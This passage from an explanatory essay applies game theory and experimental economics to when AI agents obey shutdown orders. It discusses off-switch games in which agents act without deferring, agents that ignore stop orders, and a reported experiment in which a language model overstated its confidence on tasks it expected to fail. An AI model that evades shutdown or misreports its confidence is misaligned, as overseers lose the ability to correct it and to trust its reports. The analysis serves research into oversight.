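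| Duty officer with a threshold of 0.4 | 0.30 | The agent must know the officer's threshold and independence |
| Agent bound to obey | 0.32 | The principal must know that the agent cannot back out, if it is to rely on orders instead of an enforced halt |

An AI agent may find it hard to check whether an announced shutdown rule is real. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests and that developers control much of what the systems see. An agent could therefore suspect that the rule, or a log that seems to confirm it, is part of a test. Forethought discusses a proposal for companies to adopt a public policy on when they will be honest with AI systems, but the policy helps only if the systems believe the company has adopted it.

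Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that a company publish a special string of text and promise to attach it only to statements it has verified as honest. Models could learn about the string from their training data, and the company would by default filter it out of requests from anyone else. An operator could use the string to mark a shutdown rule as genuine. The agent would still have to trust the company's filter and its account of what the string means.

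## Orders and disobedience in firms

In most of the models so far, a larger bias made a stop order harder to believe. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, modeled a firm in which a manager chooses a project and a subordinate carries it out, and found that her orders can instead be more credible when his preferences differ from hers. Their results concern effort on a project, so they may not apply to shutdown.

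### A manager who needs willing work

Suppose a firm can either replace its old billing system or repair it. Only one option will work, and each is equally likely at the outset. The manager (the principal) has private evidence that points to the right option 70% of the time. She orders one of the two, and an implementer (the agent) then learns how much effort the job would take and decides whether to do it. He can withhold his effort but cannot switch to the other option. The project succeeds only if she chose correctly and he makes the effort.

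A success is worth 2 to the manager if the firm replaces the system and 1 if it repairs it. A success is worth 1 to the implementer if the firm uses the option he prefers and 0.5 if it uses the other. When the manager gives the order, she knows only the probability *s* that he also prefers replacement. His effort cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This set-up follows the earlier working paper by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), with numbers added for illustration.

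If the implementer believes that orders follow the evidence, he thinks any order is right with probability 0.7. A project he likes is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 to him, so he makes the effort 70% of the time. He makes the effort 35% of the time for a project he dislikes.

The manager is tempted to ignore her evidence when it favours repair. Ordering the repair is right with probability 0.7 and earns her 1 if it succeeds. Ordering the replacement is right with probability 0.3 but earns her 2. She follows the evidence if

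0.7 × [0.35*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*)] × 1 ≥ 0.3 × [0.7*s* + 0.35(1 − *s*)] × 2.

The square brackets give the probability that the implementer makes the effort. The condition simplifies to 0.49 − 0.245*s* ≥ 0.21 + 0.21*s*, so *s* can be at most about 0.62. When the evidence favours replacement, she orders it for any *s*.

With evidence of accuracy α and the same uniform effort costs, the general limit is

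*s* ≤ [α*b*₁*B*₂ − (1 − α)*b*₂*B*₁] / [(*b*₁ − *b*₂)(α*B*₂ + (1 − α)*B*₁)],

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the implementer's benefits from his favourite and from the other project, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the manager's.

| Chance of shared tastes | What the manager does when the evidence favours repair | Chance that an order to replace is right | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Always orders the repair | 70% | 37% |
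| 0.75 | Orders the replacement 41% of the time | 58% | 30% |
| 0.90 | Always orders the replacement | 50% | 24% |

Above about 0.86, the implementer learns nothing from her orders. He probably likes the replacement too, so she can count on his effort even when she has weak grounds for ordering it. She loses that advantage with an implementer who may prefer the repair.

At an accuracy of 0.7, the manager would follow the evidence if effort didn't depend on taste, because 0.7 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2. When she ignores the evidence, it is because the implementer is likely to share her enthusiasm for her favourite. At an accuracy of 0.65, she would choose her favourite if effort were guaranteed, and she follows the evidence only if *s* is below about 0.44, meaning the implementer is more likely to disagree with her than to agree. At 0.8 or above, she follows the evidence whatever his tastes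 are.

### What disagreement costs

An implementer who disagrees is less motivated. When orders follow the evidence, half of them are for the project he dislikes, and he makes the effort on those only half as often as on the others. Landier and colleagues compare this firm with one where both people always favour the same project and the manager always orders it. At an accuracy of 0.7, the comparison has three parts:

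- The manager chooses correctly 70% of the time instead of 50%, which multiplies the chance of success by 1.4.
- The implementer has more faith in the order and works more often, which multiplies it by 1.4 again.
- He dislikes half of his assignments, which multiplies it by 0.75.

The product is 1.47, so the chance of success rises from 25% to about 37%. If the evidence were right less than about 58% of the time, the loss of motivation would outweigh the gains, and the owner would do better with two people who agree.

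A manager who hires her own implementer is more reluctant to accept disagreement. In this example, she prefers a like-minded implementer until her evidence is right two-thirds of the time. The owner would therefore want to make the hiring decision when her evidence is right between 58% and 67% of the time. Landier and colleagues cite the memoir of Jean-Marie Messier, the former head of the French media group Vivendi. He wanted executives who would contradict him, yet he had hired all but two of them himself after checking that they shared his vision.

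Dessein reached the opposite conclusion, that disagreement hinders communication. Landier and colleagues explain that the two parties in his model disagree over which project to choose. In their model, the manager chooses the project and the implementer carries it out. She gains nothing from a project he neglects, so she is worse off if her order fails to convince him.

Some evidence comes from real companies. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, found that firms with a smaller share of independent executives were less profitable and gave shareholders lower returns after large acquisitions. The 2005 working paper counts executives as independent if they joined the firm before the current chief executive took over. These correlations fit the theory, but the working paper acknowledges other possible explanations. For example, independent executives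 might be more willing to warn the board. The data also don't measure whether anyone believed the chief executive's orders.

### Replacing a worker who disobeys

In Landier and colleagues' model, the implementer never risks losing his job. In *Disobedience and Authority*, Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik (2006) asked when the threat of dismissal is enough to make a worker obey.

The model has two periods. In each, a worker chooses between two actions. One is worth *H* to the manager and the other is worth nothing. The worker gains *b* from the action he prefers, which may not be the one the manager needs. The manager can pay to find out the right action and order it, but she cannot carry it out herself. After the first period, she can dismiss a worker who disobeyed, at a cost *r*, and hire another who prefers the right action with probability *g*.

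The manager has to be willing to carry out her threat. A worker who disobeyed would choose the wrong action again, so keeping him is worth nothing to her, while a new worker is worth *gH* on average. She therefore dismisses him only if

*r* < *gH*.

The worker has to prefer keeping the job. If he obeys, he gives up *b* now but gains it in the second period, when nobody can threaten him any more. If he disobeys, he gains *b* now but then pays a cost *k* to find another job. With a weight δ on the second period, he obeys if

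*k* > *b*(1 − δ)/δ.

With *H* = 1, *g* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the manager's threat is credible if replacing the worker costs her less than 0.6, and effective if dismissal costs him more than 0.125. If either condition fails, she may have to let the worker decide, even if he knows no more than she does. A dean who cannot dismiss tenured professors is in this position when setting standards for teaching.

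An order can still be useful when the manager expects some workers to disobey, because the manager learns which ones to replace. Suppose the current worker also has a 60% chance of preferring the right action, but dismissal would hurt him too little to deter him from disobeying. If replacing him costs 0.2, an order is worth giving as long as finding out the right action costs the manager less than 0.8 × 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.128.

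Bonuses can weaken the threat of dismissal. A manager who can pay for results could keep the disobedient worker, offer him 0.5 for the right action in the second period and still earn 0.5. She would then dismiss him only if doing so cost her less than 0.1. Marino and colleagues prove that having bonuses available can leave a manager worse off, because a worker who expects one has less reason to fear disobeying.

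#### The survey evidence

Marino and colleagues tested the theory with data from the National Organizations Survey of managers and personnel officers in the United States. Respondents rated how much choice their workers had over the best way to do their assignments, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). They also rated, on a four-point scale, how hard it was to hire people with the necessary skills. The sample included only corporations with at least 20 employees.

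| Survey | Firms | Increase in worker choice per step of hiring difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 310 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 1996–97, with controls | 309 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 2002 | 97 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 2002, with controls | 86 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Before controls, moving from the easiest hiring to the hardest was associated with about a third of a point more choice in the earlier survey and about 0.6 points more in the later one. In 1996–97, firms whose training was mostly useful to other employers as well scored 0.37 points higher than firms that gave no training. This fits the prediction that workers who can easily find another job get more freedom. Firms whose training was useful only to themselves scored 0.18 points higher than firms that gave none, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

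The relationship is weak. On its own, hiring difficulty accounts for 1.3% of the variation in worker choice in the earlier survey and 5.1% in the later one. Workers who are hard to replace may also have more freedom because they know more than their managers, and Marino and colleagues note that the survey does not measure this knowledge. The survey also measured how much choice workers had, not how often they disobeyed, so it tests only the predicted result of disobedience.

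### From work orders to stop orders

The billing manager chooses carefully because a reluctant implementer can ruin her project. An agent that ignores a stop order does no comparable damage, so the principal in the yes-or-no model still gives the order whenever it wants the agent to stop. Disagreement makes the agent less likely to obey, but it doesn't make the principal more selective about when to give the order.

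The argument regains some force if stopping properly takes work, as it does in the database migration. Suppose an agent that dislikes stopping does this work carelessly half the time, and the resulting mess lowers the principal's payoff by 0.4. Each stop then lowers the payoff by an extra 0.2 on average, which has the same effect as a charge of 0.2 on every order. The principal now gives orders selectively enough that the agent with a threshold of 0.7 obeys.

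Landier and colleagues also consider an implementer who can choose the project himself and treats the manager's order as advice, which is closer to requested shutdown. An informative equilibrium then requires the evidence to be accurate enough for him to accept a project he dislikes. With benefits of 1 and 0.5, it has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Above that threshold, the manager in the example would follow her evidence even without an implementer who is likely to disagree. Below it, she would follow her evidence only with such an implementer, but he would ignore her order. Disagreement therefore doesn't help in this example, where the two thresholds coincide because both people value their favourite project twice as much as the alternative. It could still help with other numbers.

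Van den Steen's *Too Motivated?* shows that caring more about success can make an agent who is free to disobey more likely to follow his own view when he openly disagrees with the person giving him orders about the best course of action. Training an AI agent to care more about the result could therefore make it less willing to stop for an operator whose judgement it doubts.

#### Choosing the agent's preferences

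A firm has to find workers with suitable tastes, whereas an AI developer can partly train such tastes into its agent. If the developer only wants the agent to obey the operator's orders, the simplest remedy is to reduce the bias. Lowering the agent's threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 is enough to make it obey the operator whose threshold is 0.2, without any engineered disagreement.

Disagreement may still be useful to a company whose operator stops jobs too readily. Suppose the company's own threshold is 0.5. If the agent obeys every order from this operator, the company gains 0.08 per job compared with never stopping. If the agent's threshold is 0.7, the operator has to bind itself to the 0.4 rule to be obeyed at all, and the company gains 0.12. The stubborn agent forces the operator to be more careful, much as the implementer does in the billing example. But if the operator cannot make this commitment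 credible, the agent will ignore even orders about the worst faults. An independent check on the operator, or a duty officer with a higher threshold, could achieve the same discipline with less risk.

In Landier and colleagues' model, the manager is also unsure what her implementer prefers. An operator who works with many copies of one AI model would soon learn its preferences, so the operator's estimate of the chance that they share preferences would approach 0 or 1. If the agent reliably shares the operator's preferences, the billing example predicts that orders will stop conveying information. A company that both trains the agent and gives it orders has the same temptation as a manager who hires her own staff.

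#### Replacing an AI agent

Restarting a job with a different AI agent may take minutes, which would make the threat of replacement more credible than it is for most human workers. Replacing a model that a company has built into hundreds of processes could cost far more. Under Marino and colleagues' condition, such a company would struggle to enforce its orders, even though each copy is cheap to replace.

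The threat of dismissal also requires an agent that cares about being replaced. If its objective covers only the current job, δ is zero and no future loss can deter it. An agent that values its future may obey minor instructions to protect it, but threatening to dismiss it for ignoring a permanent shutdown order adds nothing, because obeying would end that future too. The threat works better for temporary stops, after which an obedient agent can resume work.

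Many disobedient agents are harder to control than one. Marino and colleagues extend their model to a manager who can replace only a limited number of workers. Suppose the manager can replace 10, and a worker obeys only if disobedience carries at least a 50% chance of dismissal. If each worker independently has a 40% chance of wanting to disobey, the manager can control a group of about 50, because only about 20 of them are likely to want to disobey. If the workers are all copies of one AI agent, they either all want to disobey or all want to obey, and the largest group the manager can reliably control falls to 20. The company could avoid this limit by replacing the model behind every copy at once, but it would have to pay for the replacement.

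Control over equipment can also support authority. Van den Steen (2010), in *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, argues that a firm's ownership of its assets, combined with weak financial incentives, gives managers authority over employees who openly disagree with them. A company that controls the servers and credentials an AI agent needs has a similar advantage, provided the agent cannot obtain them elsewhere. If the company can withdraw them immediately, though, it can stop the agent whether or not the agent obeys.

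Without any formal sanction, obedience has to rest on the value of continuing to work together. *Simon says?* (Rantakari, 2025) describes two parties who collaborate repeatedly, one of whom may evaluate both tasks and tell the other what to do. The superior benefits mainly from controlling what the subordinate knows, since a subordinate who knows less has fewer chances to act in its own interest. But the subordinate's ignorance also tempts the superior to give self-serving orders. An operator who hides the condition of the database from the migration agent could make it harder for the agent to pick its own moment to disobey, but could also give it more reason to suspect the order.

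## When the agent also knows something: file deletion and the damaged shelf

An agent often knows things that its principal does not. The migration agent can read its own logs, and a warehouse robot can sense a shelf giving way under its arm. Two parties who want the same result would do best to pool what they know, but a stop order reflects only what the principal knows. The agent may have no way to convey what it knows except by choosing when to ask.

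In the off-switch game, the agent defers because the principal knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025), each party sees only part of the facts, although both still receive the same payoff.

### Why the agent should not always wait

In their File Deletion Game, the principal wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job, and only the agent knows whether it is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The agent can run the code at once, wait for the principal's decision, or drop the code, which is worth 0. Running it is worth the following to both parties:

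| Principal's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, the principal expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she stops it. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and lets it run. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

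Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The principal answers as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of strategies.

The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. Running it is worth 3, but the principal would have stopped it because she could not tell it from code that crashes her computer. On version 2.0, legacy code runs and fails under both policies. The principal is perfectly rational, yet she is better off on average when the agent takes the decision away from her.

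This happens only when each side knows something the other does not. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the principal knows everything the agent knows. If the agent knows everything the principal knows, it never needs to defer.

### Deferring as a message

Under the better policy, the principal can infer from the agent's question that the code is modern. In this game, this doesn't change her answer, because she would have stopped the code on version 1.0 and allowed it on version 2.0 anyway. The agent helps by choosing which cases to bring to her.

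In another of the paper's examples, what the principal infers from being asked does change her answer. Each party privately sees a number, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Whichever number the principal sees, she expects 0.5 from the action, so if she infers nothing from being asked, she always approves, and the average is 0.5. The two do better if the agent acts when it sees 1 and asks when it sees 2. When asked, a principal who also sees 2 knows that the numbers match and stops the action, which raises the average to 0.75.

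Real people may not reason this way. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who cannot coordinate beforehand think only a step or two ahead, and they also model a principal who ignores what the agent's question implies. Giving this principal more information can lower the payoff. Suppose she sees one of three conditions and the agent sees whether its code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

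| Condition | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 |
| Second | +2 | −3 |
| Third | −4 | −4 |

If she can recognise only the third condition, she approves the code in the other two, where she expects 0.25. The agent asks about type A and drops type B, for an average of 1/2. If she can tell all three apart, she stops everything in the second condition, where she expects −0.5, and the average falls to 1/3. She overlooks that the agent could have dropped type B for her. An agent that controlled what she saw would have a reason to show her less, even though it wants exactly what she wants.

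### When better information reduces deference

An agent may also defer less to a better-informed principal even when the principal draws the right inferences. One variant of the File Deletion Game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Principal's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the principal sees only the first digit of the version number. She then stops all code on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and allows it on 2.0. The agent does best to wait every time, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the full version number, she also allows code on version 1.1, where she expects a payoff of 0.5. The agent now waits only with type B and runs type A without asking. The average payoff rises to 8/6, or 4/3.

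The agent's behaviour changes because of her answer on version 1.1. Before, asking about type A avoided a loss of 2 on version 1.1 but gave up a gain of 1 on version 1.0. Once she allows code on version 1.1, asking no longer prevents the loss but still blocks the gain.

Hiding facts from an agent to keep it dependent could also backfire by leaving the operator with less control. In another example, an agent offers to fix bugs for a programmer whose skill it cannot observe. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks the programmer when there are few or some and acts alone when there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

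### Adding words

If the agent acts alone because it has no other way to share what it knows, letting the parties talk seems like the obvious remedy. Garber and colleagues add a round of cheap talk in which each party can send one message before the agent chooses.

In the original File Deletion Game, a one-word message from either side is enough to let the other make every decision. If the agent reports the type of code, the principal decides and the agent always waits. If the principal reports her version, the agent decides and never waits. Both arrangements earn an average of 2, so there is no payoff reason to prefer the one that leaves the principal in charge.

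Adding messages never lowers the best joint payoff, because the parties can leave the extra ones unused, but it can reduce deference. Suppose a server has one of three faults and one of four equally common set-ups. The agent sees the fault and proposes a repair, while the principal sees the set-up.

| Set-up | Fault 1 (10% of cases) | Fault 2 (10%) | Fault 3 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | −100 | −2 |
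| B | −100 | +50 | −2 |
| C | −100 | −100 | +3 |
| D | +100 | +100 | +10 |

- With no messages, the agent always waits and the principal approves the repair only in set-up D. The average is 7.
- With two messages, the agent uses them to tell her whether it has found fault 1 or fault 2, and it repairs fault 3 without asking. The average is 9.3, but the agent now defers in only 20% of cases.
- With three messages, the agent names every fault and always waits. The average is 10.1.

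With two messages, an agent that still deferred on fault 3 would have to use the same message for it as for another fault, and would average 9.1. The table adapts one in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The original numbers produce a tie here, so the agent could also keep deferring without lowering its average. Making the first two faults rarer and their stakes higher can bring the share of cases in which the agent defers arbitrarily close to zero.

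Preventing the principal from sending messages is no safer. In another of the paper's examples, the agent waits in 40% of cases when the principal can first send it one of two messages, but in only 20% when she can send none.

The agent avoids shutdown only when doing so raises the principal's own payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this still matters because a payoff function may leave out part of what the principal values, and an agent that acts alone to maximise such a function is a cause for concern. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts their game and adds a penalty for any first move that permanently removes later options.

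### The damaged shelf

In the File Deletion Game, the agent acts alone because doing so gives a higher joint payoff. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a robot that acts alone even though both parties would prefer it to stop.

The robot (the agent) proposes to take an item from the top shelf of a warehouse rack at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors show that the bracket under the shelf has partly collapsed. The floor operator (the principal) cannot see this, but she knows how much each outcome matters to her.

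| Result | Value to the operator | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| **Average value** | | **−840** | **+430** |

The robot can go ahead or ask the operator first. Asking lowers both parties' payoffs by 100, but the operator can stop the robot only if it asks. She can then choose to let it continue or to stop it, and stopping is worth 0.

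Both parties start from a 30% chance that the bracket is damaged. The operator therefore values the retrieval at

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49.

She would stop it only if she put the chance of damage above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

The robot knows that the retrieval is worth −840 and would like her to stop it. But if she infers nothing from its question, she still expects +49 and tells it to continue, so asking turns a loss of 840 into a loss of 940. The robot foresees this and does not ask.

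Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. If it asks, she can infer that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot still has to decide whether asking is worth losing 100, because it doesn't know her values. It assigns a 50% probability each to the values in the table and to others under which she would accept the retrieval even from a damaged shelf. When the bracket is damaged, asking gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Over all retrievals, the average gain is 0.30 × 320 = 96.

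Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would want to stop exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how common damaged brackets are. If the operator has the values in the table, the gain from understanding the question is 0.30 × (840 − 100) = 222 per retrieval.

| Share of damaged brackets | Her estimate before any question | Her average if she reads nothing into questions | Her average if she understands them |
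|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −78 | 218 | 218 |
| 30% | +49 | 49 | 271 |
| 10% | +303 | 303 | 377 |

When 40% of the brackets are damaged, the operator is pessimistic enough to stop the robot whenever it asks, so it asks when it should. If some brackets are repaired so that only 30% are damaged, she becomes optimistic enough to let the robot proceed when it asks. Her average payoff then falls from 218 to 49, because the robot stops warning her.

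Neither party can escape this outcome by changing its behaviour alone. If the robot starts asking, it loses 100 and the operator still lets it continue. If she starts treating questions as warnings, nothing changes because the robot never asks. As in a babbling equilibrium, messages convey no information, but a warning in plain words could solve the problem. The robot would want the operator to believe that the bracket is damaged only if that were true, because a false warning would lose it a retrieval worth 430 and a further 100. The warning therefore passes Farrell and Rabin's self-signalling test.

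Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible, or scarce enough to be informative. Scarcity matters in the example because the operator now stops the robot whenever it asks. If the robot also asks about sound brackets, it loses good retrievals, and the gain of 96 disappears once it asks about 44% of the sound ones. The same difficulty can arise in software. Tong describes a coding agent that discovers a planned change will expose a hidden fault in a login system, but its supervisor, the chief executive, cannot read the code.

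### Learning what a question means

The parties may overcome the problem in repeated rounds. Tong assumes that the bracket's condition stays the same and that a stop lasts only one round.

The operator can learn from what happens when the robot doesn't ask. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the bracket is damaged, because neither happens with a sound one. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a damaged bracket, so it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%. If the bracket is damaged, a single retrieval without asking is therefore enough to take her estimate past 34%, but it costs 840 on average.

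Learning takes longer when each retrieval gives less evidence. If *L* is the distance in log-odds between her first estimate and her threshold, η is the average evidence from one retrieval, and *M* is the most that one result can shift her estimate towards damage, then the expected number of retrievals is between *L*/η and (*L* + *M*)/η. For example, if mishaps occur in 20% of retrievals with a damaged bracket and 10% with a sound one, and her threshold is still 34%, an operator who starts at 1% needs between 88 and 104 retrievals on average.

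The robot could instead ask every time, even though the operator at first lets it continue. In Tong's version, she decides whether to intervene before she considers the question, but she remembers it in the next round. The loss is 940 in the first round and only the 100 for asking in each later round, because she then stops the retrieval. If the next round counts for 90% as much as the current one, always asking is better than never asking when the chance that she would want to stop exceeds about 13%.

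Tong compares this policy only with never asking, not with letting the operator learn from results. In the shelf example, a question has no advantage under this delay, because the operator learns enough from one retrieval anyway and skipping the question saves 100. But for the operator who starts at 1%, one question could replace around a hundred retrievals from a damaged shelf.

Asking works so quickly because the operator already knows that the robot asks only about damaged brackets. The model does not explain how she learned this. There is some evidence that parties can learn such a convention by practice. Overman and Bayati (2025) found in *The Oversight Game* that two separately trained language models learned to ask and to intervene at risky points, though their model, the predecessor of Tong's, has no private information.

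### Adding a bias

The parties in both games share one payoff, so every loss so far comes from failed coordination. A conflict of interest can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the operator is known to have the values in the table and understands the robot's questions, but the robot earns a private bonus for each completed retrieval. When the bracket is damaged, the robot gets −840 plus the bonus by staying silent and −100 by asking, so it stays silent if the bonus exceeds 740. Explaining to the operator what a question means would not change this. If each retrieval instead carries a private penalty of more than 530 for the robot, it gains by raising a false alarm about a sound bracket.

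Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a bias of the first kind, although only the agent in their model has private information. The agent earns a fee whenever the user gives it a task. It knows whether it is likely to succeed, and tells the user whether its confidence is high or low. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-round game. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could safely claim high confidence on hard tasks too. They then put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that reporting this way destroys 68% of what the user and the agent could gain from delegation.

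No published model of shutdown appears to combine bias with private information on both sides. General cheap-talk models do, and many of their results are discouraging. Moreno de Barreda proves that, whatever the sender's bias, no communication is possible if the receiver's private signal is accurate enough. With a bias of 0.05, the three credible grades of a stop order fall to two if the agent's own estimate has a standard error below about 0.19, and the order conveys nothing if the standard error is below about 0.09.

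Letting the agent speak first may not help. Chiba and Hori (2020), in *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission*, let a decision maker tell a biased expert what she knows before the expert replies. Her message can convey information, but in the models they study it does not improve the expert's reply.

The agent's own information also affects whether it should bind itself to obey. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) find that a decision maker with no information facing a yes-or-no decision does equally well by listening to a slightly biased adviser or by handing over the decision, but one with private information does better to listen and decide. In the earlier example from Ishida and Shimizu, however, the agent's own check makes the principal's reports uninformative, so the agent would do better to bind itself to obey.

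These discouraging results may not carry over to the File Deletion Game. In both Ishida and Shimizu's model and Moreno de Barreda's, the parties have evidence about the same fact, so each side's knowledge can replace some of the other's. In the File Deletion Game, the version number and the type of code are different facts, and neither is much use alone. Moreno de Barreda cites Watson (1996), in which a sender with this kind of complementary information prefers to tell the truth.

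Suppose that in the File Deletion Game the principal reports her version and the agent decides, but she now suffers a private loss *k* whenever any code runs. On version 2.0, an honest report leads the agent to run only modern code, which is worth (5 − *k*)/2 to her on average. If she claims to have version 1.0, the agent runs only legacy code, which is worth (−1 − *k*)/2. On version 1.0, honesty gives her (3 − *k*)/2 and lying gives her (−5 − *k*)/2. She does better by telling the truth however large *k* is, because lying makes the agent run the wrong code without making it run code less often.

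## Laboratory tests of cheap talk and commitment

The cheap-talk models assume that a principal exaggerates whenever it gains from exaggerating, and that the agent works this out and discounts the message. Experimenters have tested both assumptions by paying people to play simple versions of these games, and have recently tried language models as senders. None of the experiments involves shutdown, but the sender corresponds to the principal and the receiver to the agent.

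### More honesty and more trust than predicted

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reported the first direct test of Sobel and Crawford's theory. The sender saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message, and the receiver then chose a number from 1 to 4. As the players' interests diverged, messages became less informative and receivers matched the true number less often. The drop in matches was weak between neighbouring levels of divergence but considerably stronger between distant ones.

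In that game, a receiver who believed the message and one who ignored it could make the same choice half the time. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, designed a version that distinguishes these receivers. Their players were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and the receiver chose any whole number from 1 to 9. A receiver who matched the secret number earned 110 points, and one who missed it by *x* earned 10*x*^1.4 fewer points. The sender's payoff followed the same formula, but its target was the secret number plus a bias that both players knew. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

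The table gives the correlations Cai and Wang observed, with the predictions of the most informative equilibrium in brackets. A correlation of 1 means one number follows the other exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.88 (1.00) |
| 1.2 | 0.90 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.87) | 0.83 (0.87) |
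| 2 | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.79 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.71) |
| 4 | 0.39 (0) | 0.54 (0) | 0.21 (0) |

Every correlation falls as the bias grows, as the theory predicts. But once the bias reaches 1.2, senders reveal more and receivers rely on them more than it predicts. At biases of 1.2 and 2, this extra communication doesn't lead to better decisions. An honest sender may be paired with a receiver who discounts the message, and an exaggerating sender with one who believes it.

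At a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, and the receiver should choose 5 whatever the message. In the experiment, senders announced "9" in 332 of 580 plays. When they did, the secret number averaged 6.0 and receivers chose 6.6 on average. When they announced "5", the secret number averaged 3.3 and receivers chose 4.3 on average. The messages carried information, but receivers did not discount them enough. In a session of 31 rounds at this bias, receivers averaged 65.7 points. They would have averaged 71.6 by choosing 5 every time, and 76.6 by making the best use of the messages.

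Cai and Wang found much the same pattern when they reduced the penalty for mistakes and when they gave senders evidence that was right only about 90% of the time. The second change matters because receivers might have trusted senders simply for being well informed.

The experiments give less support to Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, in which the sender uses one message for a whole interval of true values. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, which looks back over 25 years of evidence, describes senders who instead add an amount to the true number.

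### Limited reasoning or a dislike of lying

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender exploits that trust by adding the bias to the true number, and a level-1 receiver corrects for that. At a bias of 4, a level-2 sender always announces "9" and a level-2 receiver ignores the message. Cai and Wang tried to classify the 32 players in their 31-round session, each of whom played both roles. As senders, 2 fitted level 0, 8 fitted level 1 and 10 fitted level 2. Another 4 came close to the most profitable strategy against the receivers they faced, and 8 fitted no type.

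Senders in a population like this reveal more than the equilibrium allows, although few are reliably honest. That would do little to make an agent obey a stop order. In the yes-or-no model, an agent with a threshold of 0.7 ignores an operator with a threshold of 0.2. If some operators instead ordered a stop only when the agent would want one, and the agent couldn't tell which kind of operator had sent the order, it would obey only if at least 64% of operators were honest in this way. In Cai and Wang's session, 2 of 32 senders were consistently truthful.

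The other main explanation is that lying is itself a burden, as in Kartik's model of lying costs. People may feel guilty or find it hard to work out a good lie. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, looked for signs of both by tracking senders' eyes. They recruited 60 students at the California Institute of Technology for a similar game with numbers from 1 to 5 and biases of 0, 1 and 2. In the main version, players changed partners between rounds, and the analysis covers ten senders' eye movements.

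These senders looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number. A sender who took the receiver's point of view would have considered the other numbers more, because the receiver doesn't know which one is true. The senders' pupils also widened when they exaggerated. When there was a bias, each extra step of exaggeration was associated with pupils about 2% larger just after the choice.

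Pupils widen with both emotion and mental effort, so pupil size alone cannot separate guilt from difficulty. The senders' gaze is better evidence. If guilt restrained them, those who looked more at the receiver's payoffs should have lied less. At a bias of 2, they lied more, exaggerating by an average of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that guilt is not the only cause, but they don't dismiss it. They cite experiments by Gneezy (2005) and by Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in which people's willingness to deceive depended on how much the lie would cost someone else.

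Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment with Taiwanese players and added a simpler game with only three numbers. Senders again revealed too much, but behaviour in the simpler game was closer to equilibrium. This fits the idea that people can reason through only a limited number of steps, and it suggests that a yes-or-no stop order may lead to less accidental honesty than a graded one.

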